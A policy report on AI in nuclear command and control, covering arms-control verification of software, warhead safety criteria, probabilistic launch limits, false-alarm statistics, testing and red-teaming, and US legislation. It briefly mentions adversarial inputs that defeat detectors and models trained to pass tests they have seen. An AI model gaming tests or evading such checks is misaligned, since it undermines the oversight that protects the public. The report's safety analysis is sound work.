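Poseidon is a nuclear-powered underwater vehicle with a nuclear warhead. Vladimir Putin said that Russia tested it on 28 October 2025, launching it from a submarine and then running its reactor, according to TWZ's *Powered Test Of Poseidon Nuclear Torpedo, Putin Claims* (2025). The Khabarovsk, a submarine designed to carry Poseidon, left port for sea trials on 16 August 2026. The Barents Observer's *Russia's doomsday submarine sets sail for the first time* reports that the submarine can carry six Poseidons, each 24 metres long with a range of 10,000 kilometres.

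The proposed ban by weapon type exempts torpedoes, so Russia could sign it and keep Poseidon, an uncrewed nuclear weapon of the kind the ban seems meant to stop. Poseidon is often called a drone, but analysts generally consider it a giant torpedo, according to United24 Media's *What's Inside Russia's Top Secret Khabarovsk Submarine*. A crewed submarine launches it and it does not come back. CNAS nevertheless lists it, under its earlier name of Status-6, among the projects that might make a state object to the ban.

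A ban could limit how long a nuclear weapon may travel after the last human decision. This would be more useful than banning "autonomous" nuclear weapons, a term that could also cover ballistic missiles, since they steer themselves after launch. A ballistic missile reaches its target in about half an hour. Russia's Poseidon torpedo, at 100 kilometres an hour, would need about four days to cover its full range, and would be out of reach of ordinary radio for much of that time. In four days the war could end, or the government that fired the weapon could discover that the warning it acted on was false. A limit of ten hours, to take an arbitrary figure, would allow ballistic missiles and ordinary cruise missiles but not a Poseidon crossing an ocean. Russia could still keep the weapon by promising to fire it only from close range, and nobody could check that promise in advance.

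Russia would probably refuse anyway, because Poseidon is a second-strike weapon and Russia has spent at least a decade developing it. CNAS argued in 2021 that states would more easily give up platforms that nobody had deployed. That argument is less persuasive for Poseidon now that its submarine is at sea and a second is under construction. It still applies to uncrewed nuclear bombers, which Russian officers have discussed but no state appears to have fielded.

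Dual-capable drones, which could carry either conventional or nuclear weapons, raise a different problem of definition. Su and colleagues propose an international ban on autonomous nuclear weapon systems, but add that it might have to cover all dual-capable platforms, because a state could otherwise classify its system as conventional. Defining "capable" as able to lift a warhead would extend the ban to large conventional drones that armed forces will not give up. A narrower ban could cover only drones fitted with the racks, wiring and code equipment that a nuclear weapon needs, which inspectors could check. The United States altered its B-1B bombers so that they could no longer carry nuclear weapons, and under New START it let Russian inspectors examine the changes. But a state could make the missing parts for its drones in advance and install them in a crisis.

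### Why software is harder to check than missiles

Arms inspectors have mostly counted or measured objects. Under the INF Treaty, they used a detector that measured neutrons from the warheads to tell the banned Soviet SS-20 missile from the permitted SS-25, which looked the same from outside. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* notes that trained experts on both sides could check the neutron reading against an objective standard, but research on the inner workings of neural networks has yet to produce evidence that experts would generally accept.

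Software is harder to inspect than missiles, which take months to build and are hard to conceal. An engineer can copy a program in seconds, hide the copy on a small drive and change the original once the inspectors have left. Inspectors could record a digital fingerprint of the program, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, and compare it on their next visit. A match would show that the file was the same, but not that the command post was running it. The most important setting, which determines whether an alert waits for an officer, may not be in the AI model.

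In 1994 the United States and Russia agreed to stop aiming their missiles at each other, a limit that depended on software. According to *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, either country could reportedly restore the wartime targets of its whole arsenal in about ten seconds, and a Russian missile launched without a flight plan would automatically revert to its target in the United States. The agreement had some political value but gave neither side any real protection.

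Many proposals for checking AI agreements rely on monitoring hardware rather than software. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) says that software spreads easily and is hard to monitor, but that hardware controls would probably not be enough either. The draft treaty on superintelligence would gather most AI chips into monitored facilities. This may work for training very large models, which takes thousands of specialized chips, but a program that triggered a launch could run on one ordinary computer outside those facilities.

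### What each method could prove

Physical separation is the closest equivalent to counting missiles. The computers that run AI would have no connection to the equipment that sends launch orders, except through a person. Where data has to pass between networks, engineers can use a one-way link, such as an optical cable with a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other. Warning data could then reach an officer's screen, but nothing from the AI system could reach the launch transmitter. An inspector could confirm this for one site by tracing the cables, and later changes to the software would not undo the separation. The inspection could not rule out a second command post or a hidden radio link, or establish whether the officer ever questions what the screen shows. It would also expose the layout of the command post and where an attacker could cut it off, which may be the most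 sensitive information a nuclear state has. A demonstration in a replica would expose less, but inspectors could not tell from it whether the real post was the same.

Observed exercises would show how people use the system. A state could invite foreign officers to watch a drill in which the software reports attacks, some of them false, and the duty crew decides which reports to pass on. If the crew rejected false reports and no order went out, the observers would have evidence that people could refuse and sometimes did. They could not be sure that the system would behave the same way in a crisis. The automatic mode that Soviet officials discussed for Perimeter, for example, would have been switched off in peacetime. The drill would also reveal how long confirmation takes and what makes the crew suspicious, and an attacker could use that information.

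Procurement records are easier to examine. Contracts, budgets and test requirements show what functions a government has asked for, and a tender for software that sends launch orders without approval would be strong evidence of a planned violation. The absence of such a tender proves little, since a state can classify the contract or do the work itself. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) notes that finishing the work in an organization not registered as an AI developer is a similar way to evade inspections. Rivals could also use the records to learn which companies to hack and which abilities the armed forces lack. Relying on these records would burden states unequally, because the United States publishes far more of them than China or Russia.

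Some inspection methods could protect secrets by revealing only the answer to a single question. The neutron detector worked roughly this way, identifying a missile without revealing the warhead's design. The software equivalent is a zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical technique for showing that a statement about data is true without disclosing the data. In principle, a state could prove that a program never passes on a launch order without an officer's code, while keeping the program secret. This is realistic only for a small program with exact rules, so it would make sense to put the safeguard in a simple gate between the AI and the transmitter, and to verify the gate instead of the neural network. Inspectors would still need to confirm that the gate was in use, and each side would worry that the other had tampered with the equipment. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for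 AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) concludes that states need to develop secure, affordable methods of this kind well before they need them.

National intelligence, meaning a state's own satellites, intercepts and spies, does not require the consent of the state being watched. It is good at detecting tests, new antennas and submarines, but poor at discovering what software is for. On 13 November 1984 US intelligence tracked two Soviet missiles launched 40 minutes apart and saw nothing remarkable. The launches were an exercise of Perimeter, in which the first missile relayed the order that launched the second. Blair described the exercise publicly nine years later, after people who had worked on the system talked to him. A government that learns of a violation from a spy may also be unable to publish the evidence without exposing the source. Hacking a rival's command network to check its software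 would look very much like preparing to attack it, so enforcing a ban by task in this way could itself violate a ban by conduct.

A rule about conduct has the advantage that other states can see whether armed forces follow it. CNAS makes this point about uncrewed ships and aircraft, whose behaviour is visible even though their code is not. The victim of a cyberattack may likewise notice the intrusion, but will find it much harder to establish whether a person or a program directed each step. A ban on all attacks against NC3 would therefore be easier to check than a ban on only AI-run attacks, although states would be giving up more.

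### Is an unverified ban worth having?

Sceptics argue that a ban nobody can verify restrains only states that never wanted the forbidden thing. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* gives this as the reason Biden and Xi reached their statement so easily. The record is discouraging when states do want the forbidden thing. The Biological Weapons Convention has no formal verification, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes violations of it as notorious. The worst was a huge secret Soviet programme. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows "challenge inspections", but no state has ever requested one. Fairness is also a concern, because democracies, whose bureaucracies enforce the rules, may be more likely to comply.

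One reply is that mutual interest can partly substitute for verification. CNAS argues that a rival's cheating on a ban on particular uses would put an honest state at little disadvantage, because that state would want to keep people in charge of its own weapons anyway. This differs from the case of biological weapons. A rival's automatic launch system would increase the danger of accidental war for everyone, but building another in response would increase it further.

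The weakness of this reply is that states have different interests. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* argues that a state confident in its second-strike capability has less reason to take dangerous risks with AI. By the same reasoning, a state that fears losing its leaders and most of its missiles in a first strike has more reason to automate, and this is the state the ban most needs to restrain. North Korea's law on "automatic" retaliation suggests that the concern is more than theoretical.

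The risk of leaks is another restraint, because breaking a ban creates orders, budgets and test reports that someone may disclose. A leak is much more likely in the United States than in Russia or China, but it is possible in all three. A scientist who defected to Britain in 1989 exposed the Soviet biological weapons programme. By then the programme had been violating the Biological Weapons Convention for more than a decade, so fear of exposure had not been enough to stop it.

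The more a state would gain by cheating, the more a ban therefore needs verification. Secretly automating a launch gains a state little, because a hidden threat does not deter, so a ban on using AI for such tasks is worth having even if it is unverified and mostly confirms what governments already prefer. A ban on attacking NC3 is less likely to hold. It could discourage risky intrusions in peacetime, when the victim has time to investigate and protest, but in a war a state might gain a great deal by disabling its enemy's NC3 first. Early twentieth-century rules on submarine warfare failed for a similar reason. They required submarines to surface before attacking merchant ships, which left the submarines exposed and led to unrestricted submarine warfare in the First World War.

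Coe and Vaynman's trade-off also applies here, since inspections thorough enough to catch cheating might reveal too much for a state to accept. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) has the more modest aim of making it difficult to lie without getting caught. Baker recommends starting with an incomplete system whose gaps states could close quickly if relations improved. States probably have time for this because armed forces adopt AI much more slowly than companies develop it, as Perry World House points out. Two governments could begin by having their engineers jointly build and test a one-way link and a simple launch gate in a laboratory unconnected to either country's forces.

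## Technical standards for AI in nuclear command systems

A one-way link or a launch gate is of little use unless its engineers know how reliable it must be and how to test it. A technical standard specifies both. No nuclear-armed state appears to have published such a standard for AI in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). However, the United States has had numerical safety standards for its warheads since the Cold War, and some analysts would extend that approach to the decision to launch them.

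### How engineers made warheads safer

Early US bombs had a separate nuclear core, which crews inserted shortly before use. In the late 1950s designers began sealing the core inside the weapon, and switches then had to keep electricity away from the detonators. *One in a Million, Given the Accident* (Weaver, 2014) describes how a short circuit in a damaged aircraft could supply the 28-volt signal that turned many of these switches on. In January 1961 a B-52 broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and two bombs fell from it. The breakup and fall damaged or activated three of the four safety mechanisms on one bomb. The fourth, a simple low-voltage switch, stayed in its safe position.

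Officials had already tried to decide how much risk was tolerable. A Pentagon study in the 1950s assumed that the public would accept accidental nuclear explosions about as often as major natural disasters. It recommended a maximum probability of 1 in 100,000 a year for hydrogen bombs and 1 in 125 for atomic bombs. By the late 1960s several agencies were calculating these probabilities in incompatible ways. Some estimated the chance of a nuclear explosion once an accident had happened, while others included the chance of the accident itself. It was often unclear whether a figure applied to one weapon or to all of them, and whether it covered a year or a weapon's whole life.

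Carl Walske, a Pentagon official who chaired the committee linking the armed forces with the Atomic Energy Commission, settled the matter in a letter of 14 March 1968. Wolfgang (2012), in *The Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety Theme*, reproduces the text. Before a weapon receives the signal that prepares it for arming, the probability that faulty components will cause a nuclear detonation must not exceed:

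- 1 in 1 billion per weapon lifetime in normal environments, meaning the storage and handling that the weapon should survive in full working order
- 1 in 1 million per accident or exposure in abnormal environments, such as a fire or a lightning strike

The second of these figures applies only once an accident has happened and does not limit how often accidents may occur. Walske also required that a weapon have less than a 1-in-a-million chance of a nuclear detonation if its conventional explosive went off at a single point, as it might in a crash. The United States still uses essentially the same criteria.

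Nobody could prove that the weapons met these standards, because too few had been in accidents to support a statistical estimate and the range of possible accidents was too wide to test. Engineers at Sandia National Laboratories therefore studied what fire and impact did to the parts. They found that circuit boards melted and made new connections, and that a blow could force a switch closed. The engineers filled a room with burned circuit boards to persuade visiting officials.

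Their solution controlled the order in which parts fail. A metal barrier keeps stray electricity from the detonators. An opening in the barrier has a "strong link", a switch that responds only to a complex signal, which an accident is very unlikely to produce. A "weak link" inside the barrier is a part the weapon needs to detonate, and it melts well before the barrier does. A weapon in a fire should therefore be unable to detonate by the time the barrier fails, whatever caused the fire.

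In 1990, more than two decades after engineers first recommended the design, only half of the US stockpile had it. Cost was one reason for the delay. Another was that any device that prevents an accidental detonation might also prevent an intended one, and the armed forces wanted weapons that would always work when ordered and never otherwise. AI in a warning system involves a similar conflict between avoiding false alarms and avoiding missed attacks.

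Coded locks called permissive action links (PALs) guard against a different danger, the use of a weapon by someone who has it but lacks the authority to use it. A weapon with a PAL will not arm without the right code. The United States introduced the locks in the early 1960s, largely because allied forces in Europe had access to American weapons. The first were mechanical combination locks with three digits. Later versions take six or twelve, and some disable the weapon after too many wrong attempts. Unlike a strong link, which has to withstand a fire, a PAL has to withstand an intelligent opponent. The same distinction applies to AI, because an enemy may be able to cause failures at will in software that rarely fails by accident.

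None of these devices would stop a president from ordering a launch in response to a false warning. An older U.S. Air Force instruction requires "positive measures" against inadvertent arming and launching, and the armed forces analyse each weapon system for ways a missile could launch by accident or without authority. A launch that the president properly ordered on the basis of wrong information would be neither accidental nor unauthorised.

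### A limit on the probability of accidental launch

In *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, Saltini and Pan (2024) propose that nuclear-armed states first agree that AI in NC3 must not increase the risk of nuclear use, and then adopt a measurable objective, such as keeping the probability of an accidental launch below 1 in 10 million a year. Each state could combine people and machines as it liked, provided the system as a whole stayed below that limit.

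The model for these standards is the regulation of nuclear power stations. US regulators used to prescribe particular safety features without calculating how likely each kind of accident was. A 1975 study of reactor safety introduced methods for estimating those probabilities, and interest in them grew after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. By 1986 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had set a goal that a large release of radioactive material should happen less than once in a million years of reactor operation. The commission illustrates this approach with a rule for skydivers, which might require the parachute to open above 5,000 feet but not specify whether a ripcord or an automatic device opens it.

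Saltini and Pan's figure is ten times stricter than the reactor goal. They offer it as an example, not one derived from an estimate of the harm a launch would do. It happens to be close to what Walske's standard implies for the whole US stockpile. If about 3,700 warheads each have a 1-in-1-billion chance of detonating over 30 years, the combined probability is roughly 1 in 8 million a year. The new limit would be much harder to meet because it would also have to include errors by software, officers and leaders, while that calculation covers only faulty components in normal conditions.

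Deriving a limit would have to start with how much harm is acceptable. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) distinguishes risk tolerance, the amount of risk a society will withstand, from a risk threshold, the level above which someone must act. Risk tolerance is a political judgment, and different starting points lead to very different numbers. In *Comments on and Analysis of 1957 Sandia Report*, Hellman examines an early attempt that used deaths from hurricanes, tornadoes and earthquakes as the benchmark, a premise he does not necessarily accept. If 500 deaths a year were tolerable and an accidental launch would kill 5 million people, an annual launch probability of 1 in 10,000 would be acceptable, which is a thousand times looser than Saltini and Pan's limit. Average deaths are a poor measure because a country can recover from a bad hurricane season but perhaps not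 from a nuclear war.

### Dividing the limit among subsystems

A state would have to divide the allowance among all the events that could lead to an accidental launch. Saltini and Pan suggest doing this with event trees. An event tree starts with one fault, such as software reporting a threat that does not exist, and branches at each safeguard according to whether it works. The probability of an accident from that fault is the product of the probabilities along the branch where every safeguard fails. The state then adds up these accident probabilities for all the starting faults.

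Suppose, to take invented numbers, that warning software produces a convincing false attack once a year. A second system fails to correct it 1 time in 100, officers who check the original data miss the error 1 time in 100, and leaders who receive the warning order a launch 1 time in 1,000. The annual rate of accidental launch is then:

1 × 1/100 × 1/100 × 1/1,000 = 1 in 10 million

This fault alone uses up the whole allowance. If hacked data, a mistaken strike recommendation and a spurious launch order could each also start an accident, and the state divided the allowance equally among all four faults, each would have to stay below 1 in 40 million. The state could meet that limit for the first fault by improving the second system until it missed only 1 error in 400, by making convincing false attacks a quarter as frequent, or by removing AI from the function. It would also be sensible to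 divide the allowance unequally, with the largest share going to the fault that is hardest to reduce.

The last number in this calculation, how often a president would order a launch after a convincing false warning, is the least reliable because no experiment can establish it. How often officers miss errors is easier to study, although automation bias probably makes them miss more under pressure.

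A yearly average also hides how the risk varies. If a state goes through one dangerous week in ten years and faces almost no risk the rest of the time, an average of 1 in 10 million a year allows a 1-in-1-million risk during that week. Walske dealt with a similar problem by setting separate limits for normal and abnormal environments. A standard for NC3 could likewise set one limit for peacetime and another for each nuclear alert. Each limit would also have to cover a state's whole command system. If it applied to each program separately, a state with a hundred programs could run a hundred times the intended risk.

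### What an alarm is worth

A detector can be very accurate and still be wrong most of the times it raises an alarm. Suppose that 1 in 10,000 of the suspicious events it examines is a real attack. It catches 99 per cent of attacks and raises a false alarm in 1 of every 1,000 harmless cases. Among 10 million events there would be 1,000 attacks, of which it would catch 990, and 9,999,000 harmless events, of which it would misjudge 9,999. The probability that an alarm is right is therefore:

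990 ÷ (990 + 9,999) = about 9 per cent

False alarms outnumber real ones because harmless events are far more common than attacks. If a crisis raised the chance of an attack to 1 in 100, the same detector's alarms would be right 91 per cent of the time. The reliability of an alarm therefore depends heavily on a prior estimate of the chance of attack, which no engineer can supply and a frightened government is likely to set too high. A standard could require the display to show the false-alarm rate beside every alert. Those writing it should be wary of letting the software display a single "probability of attack", because that figure would look like a measurement but depend on somebody's political guess.

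A second detector greatly reduces false alarms if its errors are independent of the first one's. Two detectors with the same accuracy would both raise a false alarm in 1 harmless case in a million, and an alarm from both would be right 99 per cent of the time. But requiring both to agree would roughly double the number of missed attacks, because they would both detect the same attack only 98 per cent of the time.

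The gain shrinks quickly if the detectors share a fault. Let *p* be each detector's false-alarm rate and β the share of its false alarms that come from a cause affecting both. The rate of joint false alarms is then approximately:

βp + [(1 − β)p]²

When *p* is 1 in 1,000 and β is one tenth, the first term is 1 in 10,000, about a hundred times the rate for independent detectors. The second term hardly matters. The table shows how this changes the value of a joint alarm, with the chance of an attack still at 1 in 10,000.

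| Detectors | Joint false alarms in harmless cases | Chance that the alarm is right |
|---|---|---|
| One detector | 1 in 1,000 | 9% |
| Two, fully independent | 1 in 1,000,000 | 99% |
| Two, sharing 1% of false alarms | About 1 in 91,000 | 90% |
| Two, sharing 10% of false alarms | About 1 in 9,900 | 49% |
| Two, sharing all false alarms | 1 in 1,000 | 9% |

Weaver makes the same point about warheads. Two safety subsystems that each fail 1 time in 1,000 have a combined failure rate of 1 in a million only if they fail for different reasons, which is harder to ensure in more complex designs. A single event defeated three devices at Goldsboro. Two AI detectors could share a fault because their developers used the same recordings of missile launches, started from the same commercial model or installed the same faulty update. Even detectors that use different sensors would not be independent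 if one program cleaned the data for both. The ground radar that helped Stanislav Petrov dismiss a false alarm in 1983 worked on a different physical principle from the satellites, so sunlight on clouds could not cause the same error in it.

### How many tests would be enough

Suppose a system passes all of *n* independent tests. If its true failure rate were *p*, the chance of this would be (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5 per cent and solving for *p* gives the 95 per cent upper bound, the highest failure rate still reasonably consistent with the test record. For small *p*, the bound is about 3/*n*.

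Showing that a failure rate is below 1 in 10 million takes about 30 million tests with no failures. At one full-crew test a day, this would take about 82,000 years. A computer simulation that ran one test a second could finish in less than a year, but it would test the system only in situations the simulation's programmers had imagined. A single failure would raise the number of tests needed to about 47 million.

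The calculation also treats the limit as a rate per test, but Saltini and Pan propose a rate per year. A system that had to judge 100 alarming events a year would need a failure rate below 1 in a billion for each event, and demonstrating that would take 3 billion tests without a failure. Engineers of self-driving cars face the same difficulty. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) cites a well-known calculation that self-driving cars would have to drive about 275 million miles without a fatal accident to demonstrate a death rate as low as that of American drivers.

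The historical record cannot replace testing. Nuclear-armed states have together gone roughly 500 years, counting each state's years separately, without a known accidental launch. By the same rule, this record is consistent with any accidental launch rate up to about 1 in 170 per state per year, so it cannot distinguish a system that meets the proposed limit from one that is tens of thousands of times more dangerous.

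Dividing the requirement among several safeguards makes testing more practical. A safeguard allowed to fail 1 time in 100 needs about 300 tests without a failure, and one allowed to fail 1 time in 1,000 needs about 3,000. Wolfgang notes that warhead designers do the same, because testing a single subsystem to 1 in a million would take far more parts than anyone would make for the weapons themselves. They build two subsystems to 1 in 1,000 and put them in series. Two such safeguards fail together 1 time in a million if their failures are independent, but confirming that rate directly would take 3 million trials. The evidence for independence therefore has to come mainly from the design, and inspectors should examine it at least as closely as the test scores.

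### What testing can establish

Tests are most informative about tasks that happen often, such as recognizing missile launches. A state can also run new warning software alongside the old for a year, without letting anyone act on the results, to see how often it raises false alarms in peacetime. If the software examined 1,000 harmless hot spots a day and made no mistakes all year, the upper bound on its false alarm rate would be roughly 1 in 120,000. That bound would be too optimistic, since hot spots under the same bank of cloud are not independent trials.

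Real nuclear crises are too rare for this kind of measurement. The United States regularly tests whether launch orders would get through, partly by simulating missile launches twice a year. Nautilus Institute's *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01*, which examines the official methods for estimating how well command links perform, notes that the results are classified and that the methods do not cover AI reliability. Communications tests also do not show whether the warning that led to an order was correct. Exercises can recreate some crisis conditions, such as missing data and tired crews, but the participants know that no missiles are coming.

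Updates create another difficulty because, strictly speaking, a test record applies only to the version tested. After an update, the count of clean tests starts again at zero. With fixed rules, an engineer can often show that a change affects only one part of a program, but retraining a neural network can change its behaviour in situations unrelated to the reason for the update. Developers can repeat the old tests automatically, which will catch many such changes, but not those in situations the tests never covered.

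Failure rates measured in random tests don't hold when an adversary chooses the inputs. Suppose that one input in a billion makes a detector miss an attack. Random tests would almost certainly never find that input, and accidents would almost never produce it, but an enemy who discovered it could use it every time. The failure rate under attack therefore depends on how hard the enemy has searched, which the state doesn't know. A clean test record is thus good evidence against accidents but weak evidence against sabotage. Mishra and Reiner list reliable resistance to such deception among the technical problems that may delay military AI.

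### Standards that do not depend on one number

Several other standards would be useful even if nobody could calculate the overall probability of a launch. Su and colleagues suggest following the European Union's AI Act, which sorts civilian uses of AI by risk and places heavier duties on the riskier ones. The Federation of American Scientists also wants stricter oversight where a failure could directly affect escalation or deterrence, and notes that even a low-risk use, such as modelling how warheads age, could leak secret data. A scheme for NC3 might look like the following illustration, which is not any government's policy.

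| Function | Example | Possible minimum standard |
|---|---|---|
| Maintenance | Predicting when a radio will need repair | Ordinary software and security tests, with no output going to warning or planning staff |
| Sensor processing | Discarding false tracks or flagging a faulty sensor | Measured rates of false alarms and missed launches, with the original data still available to officers |
| Assessment and advice | Labelling tracks as an attack or drafting strike plans | A second source with separate software, attack by a red team, tests with crews under pressure, and full records |
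| Launch orders | Creating or authenticating an order | No machine learning, only fixed rules that engineers can check completely |

The main weakness of such tiers is that information moves between them. The chatbot report that nearly led US forces to board a Chinese ship in 2026 came from ordinary intelligence work, which would probably have been in a low tier. A standard should therefore classify software by the most serious decision its output can influence. It should also require a label on anything a model wrote, so that officers who receive it later know to check it.

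Red-teaming, in which a friendly team attacks a system to find its weaknesses, partly makes up for the limits of random testing. The Federation of American Scientists recommends that the team attack the software and its operators together, test people when they are tired, distracted or under pressure, and use data close to what the system would handle in service, some of which would be highly secret. Red teams are good at finding faults but cannot show that none remain. A useful standard would set how much time, access and money the team gets and require the developer to fix the faults the team finds. Requiring that the team find no faults would encourage hiring a weak team.

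Independent data channels are probably the most valuable of these measures. The United States already checks satellite warnings against ground radar, but AI could undermine this check by combining both streams before anyone sees them. To prevent that, a standard could require each stream to pass through separate software, written by different teams and trained on different data, and to reach the officer on a separate display. Software that combines the two could supplement these displays but not replace them. The officer would take somewhat longer to assess a warning but could notice when the satellite and radar data conflicted.

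A relatively cheap standard would require an AI warning system to record the sensor data, software version, output and officer's response for each alert, in a form that reveals any tampering. Investigators could then replay a near miss and find out whether the officer had corrected the system or only approved its conclusion. Over the years, the records would also provide better probability estimates for the event trees used in risk assessment. Foreign spies would want these records, however, so a state would have to guard them as closely as the warning system itself.

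Fallback is harder to define for a warning system than for a warhead. A warhead that fails safely becomes a dud, but a warning system has no equivalent, because a blank screen in a crisis might itself look like the result of an attack. Su and colleagues suggest that nuclear systems could have a shutdown mechanism like the one AI companies broadly promised for dangerous models at a summit in Seoul in 2024. Shutting down would be safe only if something else could take over. A standard could require the older rule-based software to keep running in parallel, set a maximum time for switching to it, and require crews to practise regularly without AI. The practice is important because people lose skills they don't use, and the backup would be of little use if only retired officers understood it.

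Rules for retesting after changes already exist for other nuclear software. The U.S. Air Force's *Safety Design Criteria for Nuclear Weapon Systems* (2020) requires fresh approval when someone modifies certified equipment, including its software. Air Force analysts also check that a program performs its safety-critical functions correctly and has no unintended function that could violate nuclear safety. Nobody could rule out such unintended functions in a large neural network, which is another reason to keep these networks out of equipment that handles launch orders. Elsewhere in NC3, the state could freeze each approved version and accept that its software will lag behind commercial models.

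### Do the numbers give false precision?

Critics can point out that a figure such as 1 in 10 million looks scientific even when most of its inputs are guesses, and nuclear history gives them some support. Before the Walske letter, one study estimated a 1 in 10 million chance that a given weapon in storage would detonate during its lifetime, but it also estimated that a hydrogen bomb would detonate once every 50 years if the weapons were loaded onto aircraft. More than twenty years after the criteria took effect, *Nuclear weapon safety*, an expert panel's account from the end of the Cold War, concluded that most US weapons would need changes to meet them, and that for some the data for a credible analysis did not exist.

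The space shuttle program also shows that managers can greatly underestimate the risk of failure. After the Challenger disaster of 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman reported that NASA's managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000, while working engineers put it nearer 1 in 100. The shuttles eventually flew 135 missions, two of which ended in the loss of the vehicle and crew.

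A government that wanted a new system could also use a numerical limit to justify it. It could adjust a few uncertain inputs until the estimated risk fell below the limit, and nobody outside the government could tell. In the event tree above, changing the leaders' error rate from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 would make the system appear ten times safer without any change to the system itself. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* argues that the logic of an AI arms race has already led governments to accept lower safety thresholds in exchange for faster adoption.

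Saltini and Pan accept much of this, acknowledging that the methods handle human and organizational failings badly and that states may be unable to estimate the risk with confidence. They would therefore keep some prescribed safeguards and several layers of protection, as reactor regulators do. They also argue that failing to meet or even calculate the limit would show that a promise of human control was not enough.

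The history of the Walske criteria suggests that a limit on launch probability is worth having as a design target, with a range around every estimate. The limit should not serve as a certificate that a system is safe, or as the only condition for putting AI into service. The Walske criteria improved safety even though nobody could prove compliance, because engineers who tried to meet them discovered how the parts behaved in a fire. An event tree for NC3 could similarly show which safeguard the launch probability depends on most and where two safeguards share a weakness. Those conclusions often hold even if every estimate is wrong by a factor of ten.

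### Can states share standards for secret systems?

Secrecy, the other common objection to shared standards for NC3, is less of an obstacle than it appears, because a requirement usually reveals much less than the design that satisfies it. The Walske criteria are public, and an enemy who reads them learns nothing about how to set off a warhead or disable one. The U.S. Air Force's *Safety Design Criteria for Nuclear Weapon Systems Software* (2020) is mandatory for the organizations that build such software, and anyone can download all 60 pages.

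States can share the general idea of a nuclear safeguard while keeping its details secret, as the United States did with the coded locks known as PALs. The Kennedy administration described them publicly in 1962, partly in the hope that the Soviet Union would adopt something similar. This did not compromise the locks, because their security depends on their codes and internal design. Su and colleagues cite the locks as a precedent for cooperation among nuclear-armed states on AI risks, although they date the locks' development to the 1980s, about two decades too late.

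Sharing the technology itself was much harder. After the 11 September 2001 attacks, the Bush administration considered giving PALs to Pakistan, whose arsenal many US experts thought especially vulnerable to terrorists. According to a news report quoted by Arms Control Wonk (2007), the administration decided that the law did not allow it, even though the United States had earlier helped France and Russia with sensitive matters of nuclear security. Pakistan also worried that American-made parts might contain a hidden "kill switch" that could turn off its weapons. Pakistani officials have since said that the country developed its own code locks.

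States would fear a hidden kill switch in a rival's AI more than one in a rival's electronic lock, because hidden weaknesses are harder to find in a neural network. No state would use a rival's model to determine whether it was under attack. States could realistically exchange requirements and test methods, which each could apply to its own software in private.

Weaver reports that two studies in the mid-1990s, one at Sandia and one from a NATO workshop, examined an exchange of safety practices among the five recognized nuclear-weapon states. Both favoured the exchange but suggested that informal contacts would work better than a summit. They also warned that a state may be willing to keep a safer weapon more ready for use. The US armed forces came to accept PALs partly because the locks let them disperse weapons in a crisis without losing control of them. Similarly, a government with better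 protection against false alarms might become more comfortable with launch on warning, which would undo some of the safety gained.

Engineers from rival states could begin with a shared test set of false alarms, such as those caused by failing sensors or duplicated radar tracks, which would require no secret data. Each state would run the tests on its own software and keep the results to itself. Developers might train their models to pass tests they had seen, so each state would also need new cases that it shared with no one, including the contractor developing the software.

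## National laws, reviews and supplier contracts

Most rules for AI in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) will probably be national, because a government that would never show its warning software to a rival can show it to its own legislators, auditors and lawyers. A state can also adopt national rules without waiting for other states. These rules differ mainly in what happens when officials ignore them.

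A binding rule has legal force, and in the United States a ban on spending is especially strong because officials who knowingly break one can be disciplined and, in principle, prosecuted. A statement of policy records what a government intends or a legislature prefers, and courts usually will not enforce it. A reporting duty leaves the armed forces free to act but requires them to inform others, usually a committee of Congress, which can then hold hearings or withhold money.

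### American legislation since 2023

In April 2023 Senator Ed Markey and Representatives Ted Lieu, Don Beyer and Ken Buck, three Democrats and a Republican, proposed a bill to ban federal spending on using autonomous weapons without meaningful human control to launch nuclear weapons, or to select or engage targets for a launch. Unlike most pledges, the bill defined meaningful human control, requiring people to control the choice of targets and the time, place and manner of use. Congress did not pass it. The ban would have applied only to weapons, which probably excludes planning software in a command post.

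Congress took a softer approach in the defence authorization act for fiscal year 2025, part of a yearly series of acts that set policy for the armed forces. *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026), a study of US NC3, quotes Section 1638, under which AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards". The safeguards listed in the section are the way weapons function, the validation of messages from command authorities, and the principle of "positive human actions" in carrying out a president's decision. *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, an entry in AGORA's database of AI laws, gives the section's heading as "Sense of Congress", which marks it as a statement of opinion.

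Encode, a campaign group that helped develop the provision, presents it in *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* as ensuring that final authorization stays under human control. This is an overstatement because the provision uses "should not" rather than the stronger "shall not", has no penalty, and refers to human action only in carrying out a decision, not in the warning and advice that come before it.

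Congress can write firm rules on nuclear weapons. The National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2026 made deploying at least 400 intercontinental missiles a permanent legal requirement, which only a new law could remove. It also ordered the Air Force to report on the B-21 bomber's costs and milestones in six-month steps, and told the Comptroller General, who heads Congress's audit office, to review whether the report was good enough. The Federation of American Scientists' *What's New for Nukes in the New NDAA?* describes these provisions but lists none on AI in nuclear command.

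The same act does address military AI in general. DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* (2025) describes a panel of senior officials who will study the military implications of far more advanced AI, including people's ability to override it. The panel must report to Congress by 31 January 2027, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025). LawAI, a legal research institute, also highlights the act's framework for assessing AI models and its provision on waivers of the rules for autonomous weapons. Congress could use the January report to ask about NC3, but the report doesn't have to mention nuclear weapons.

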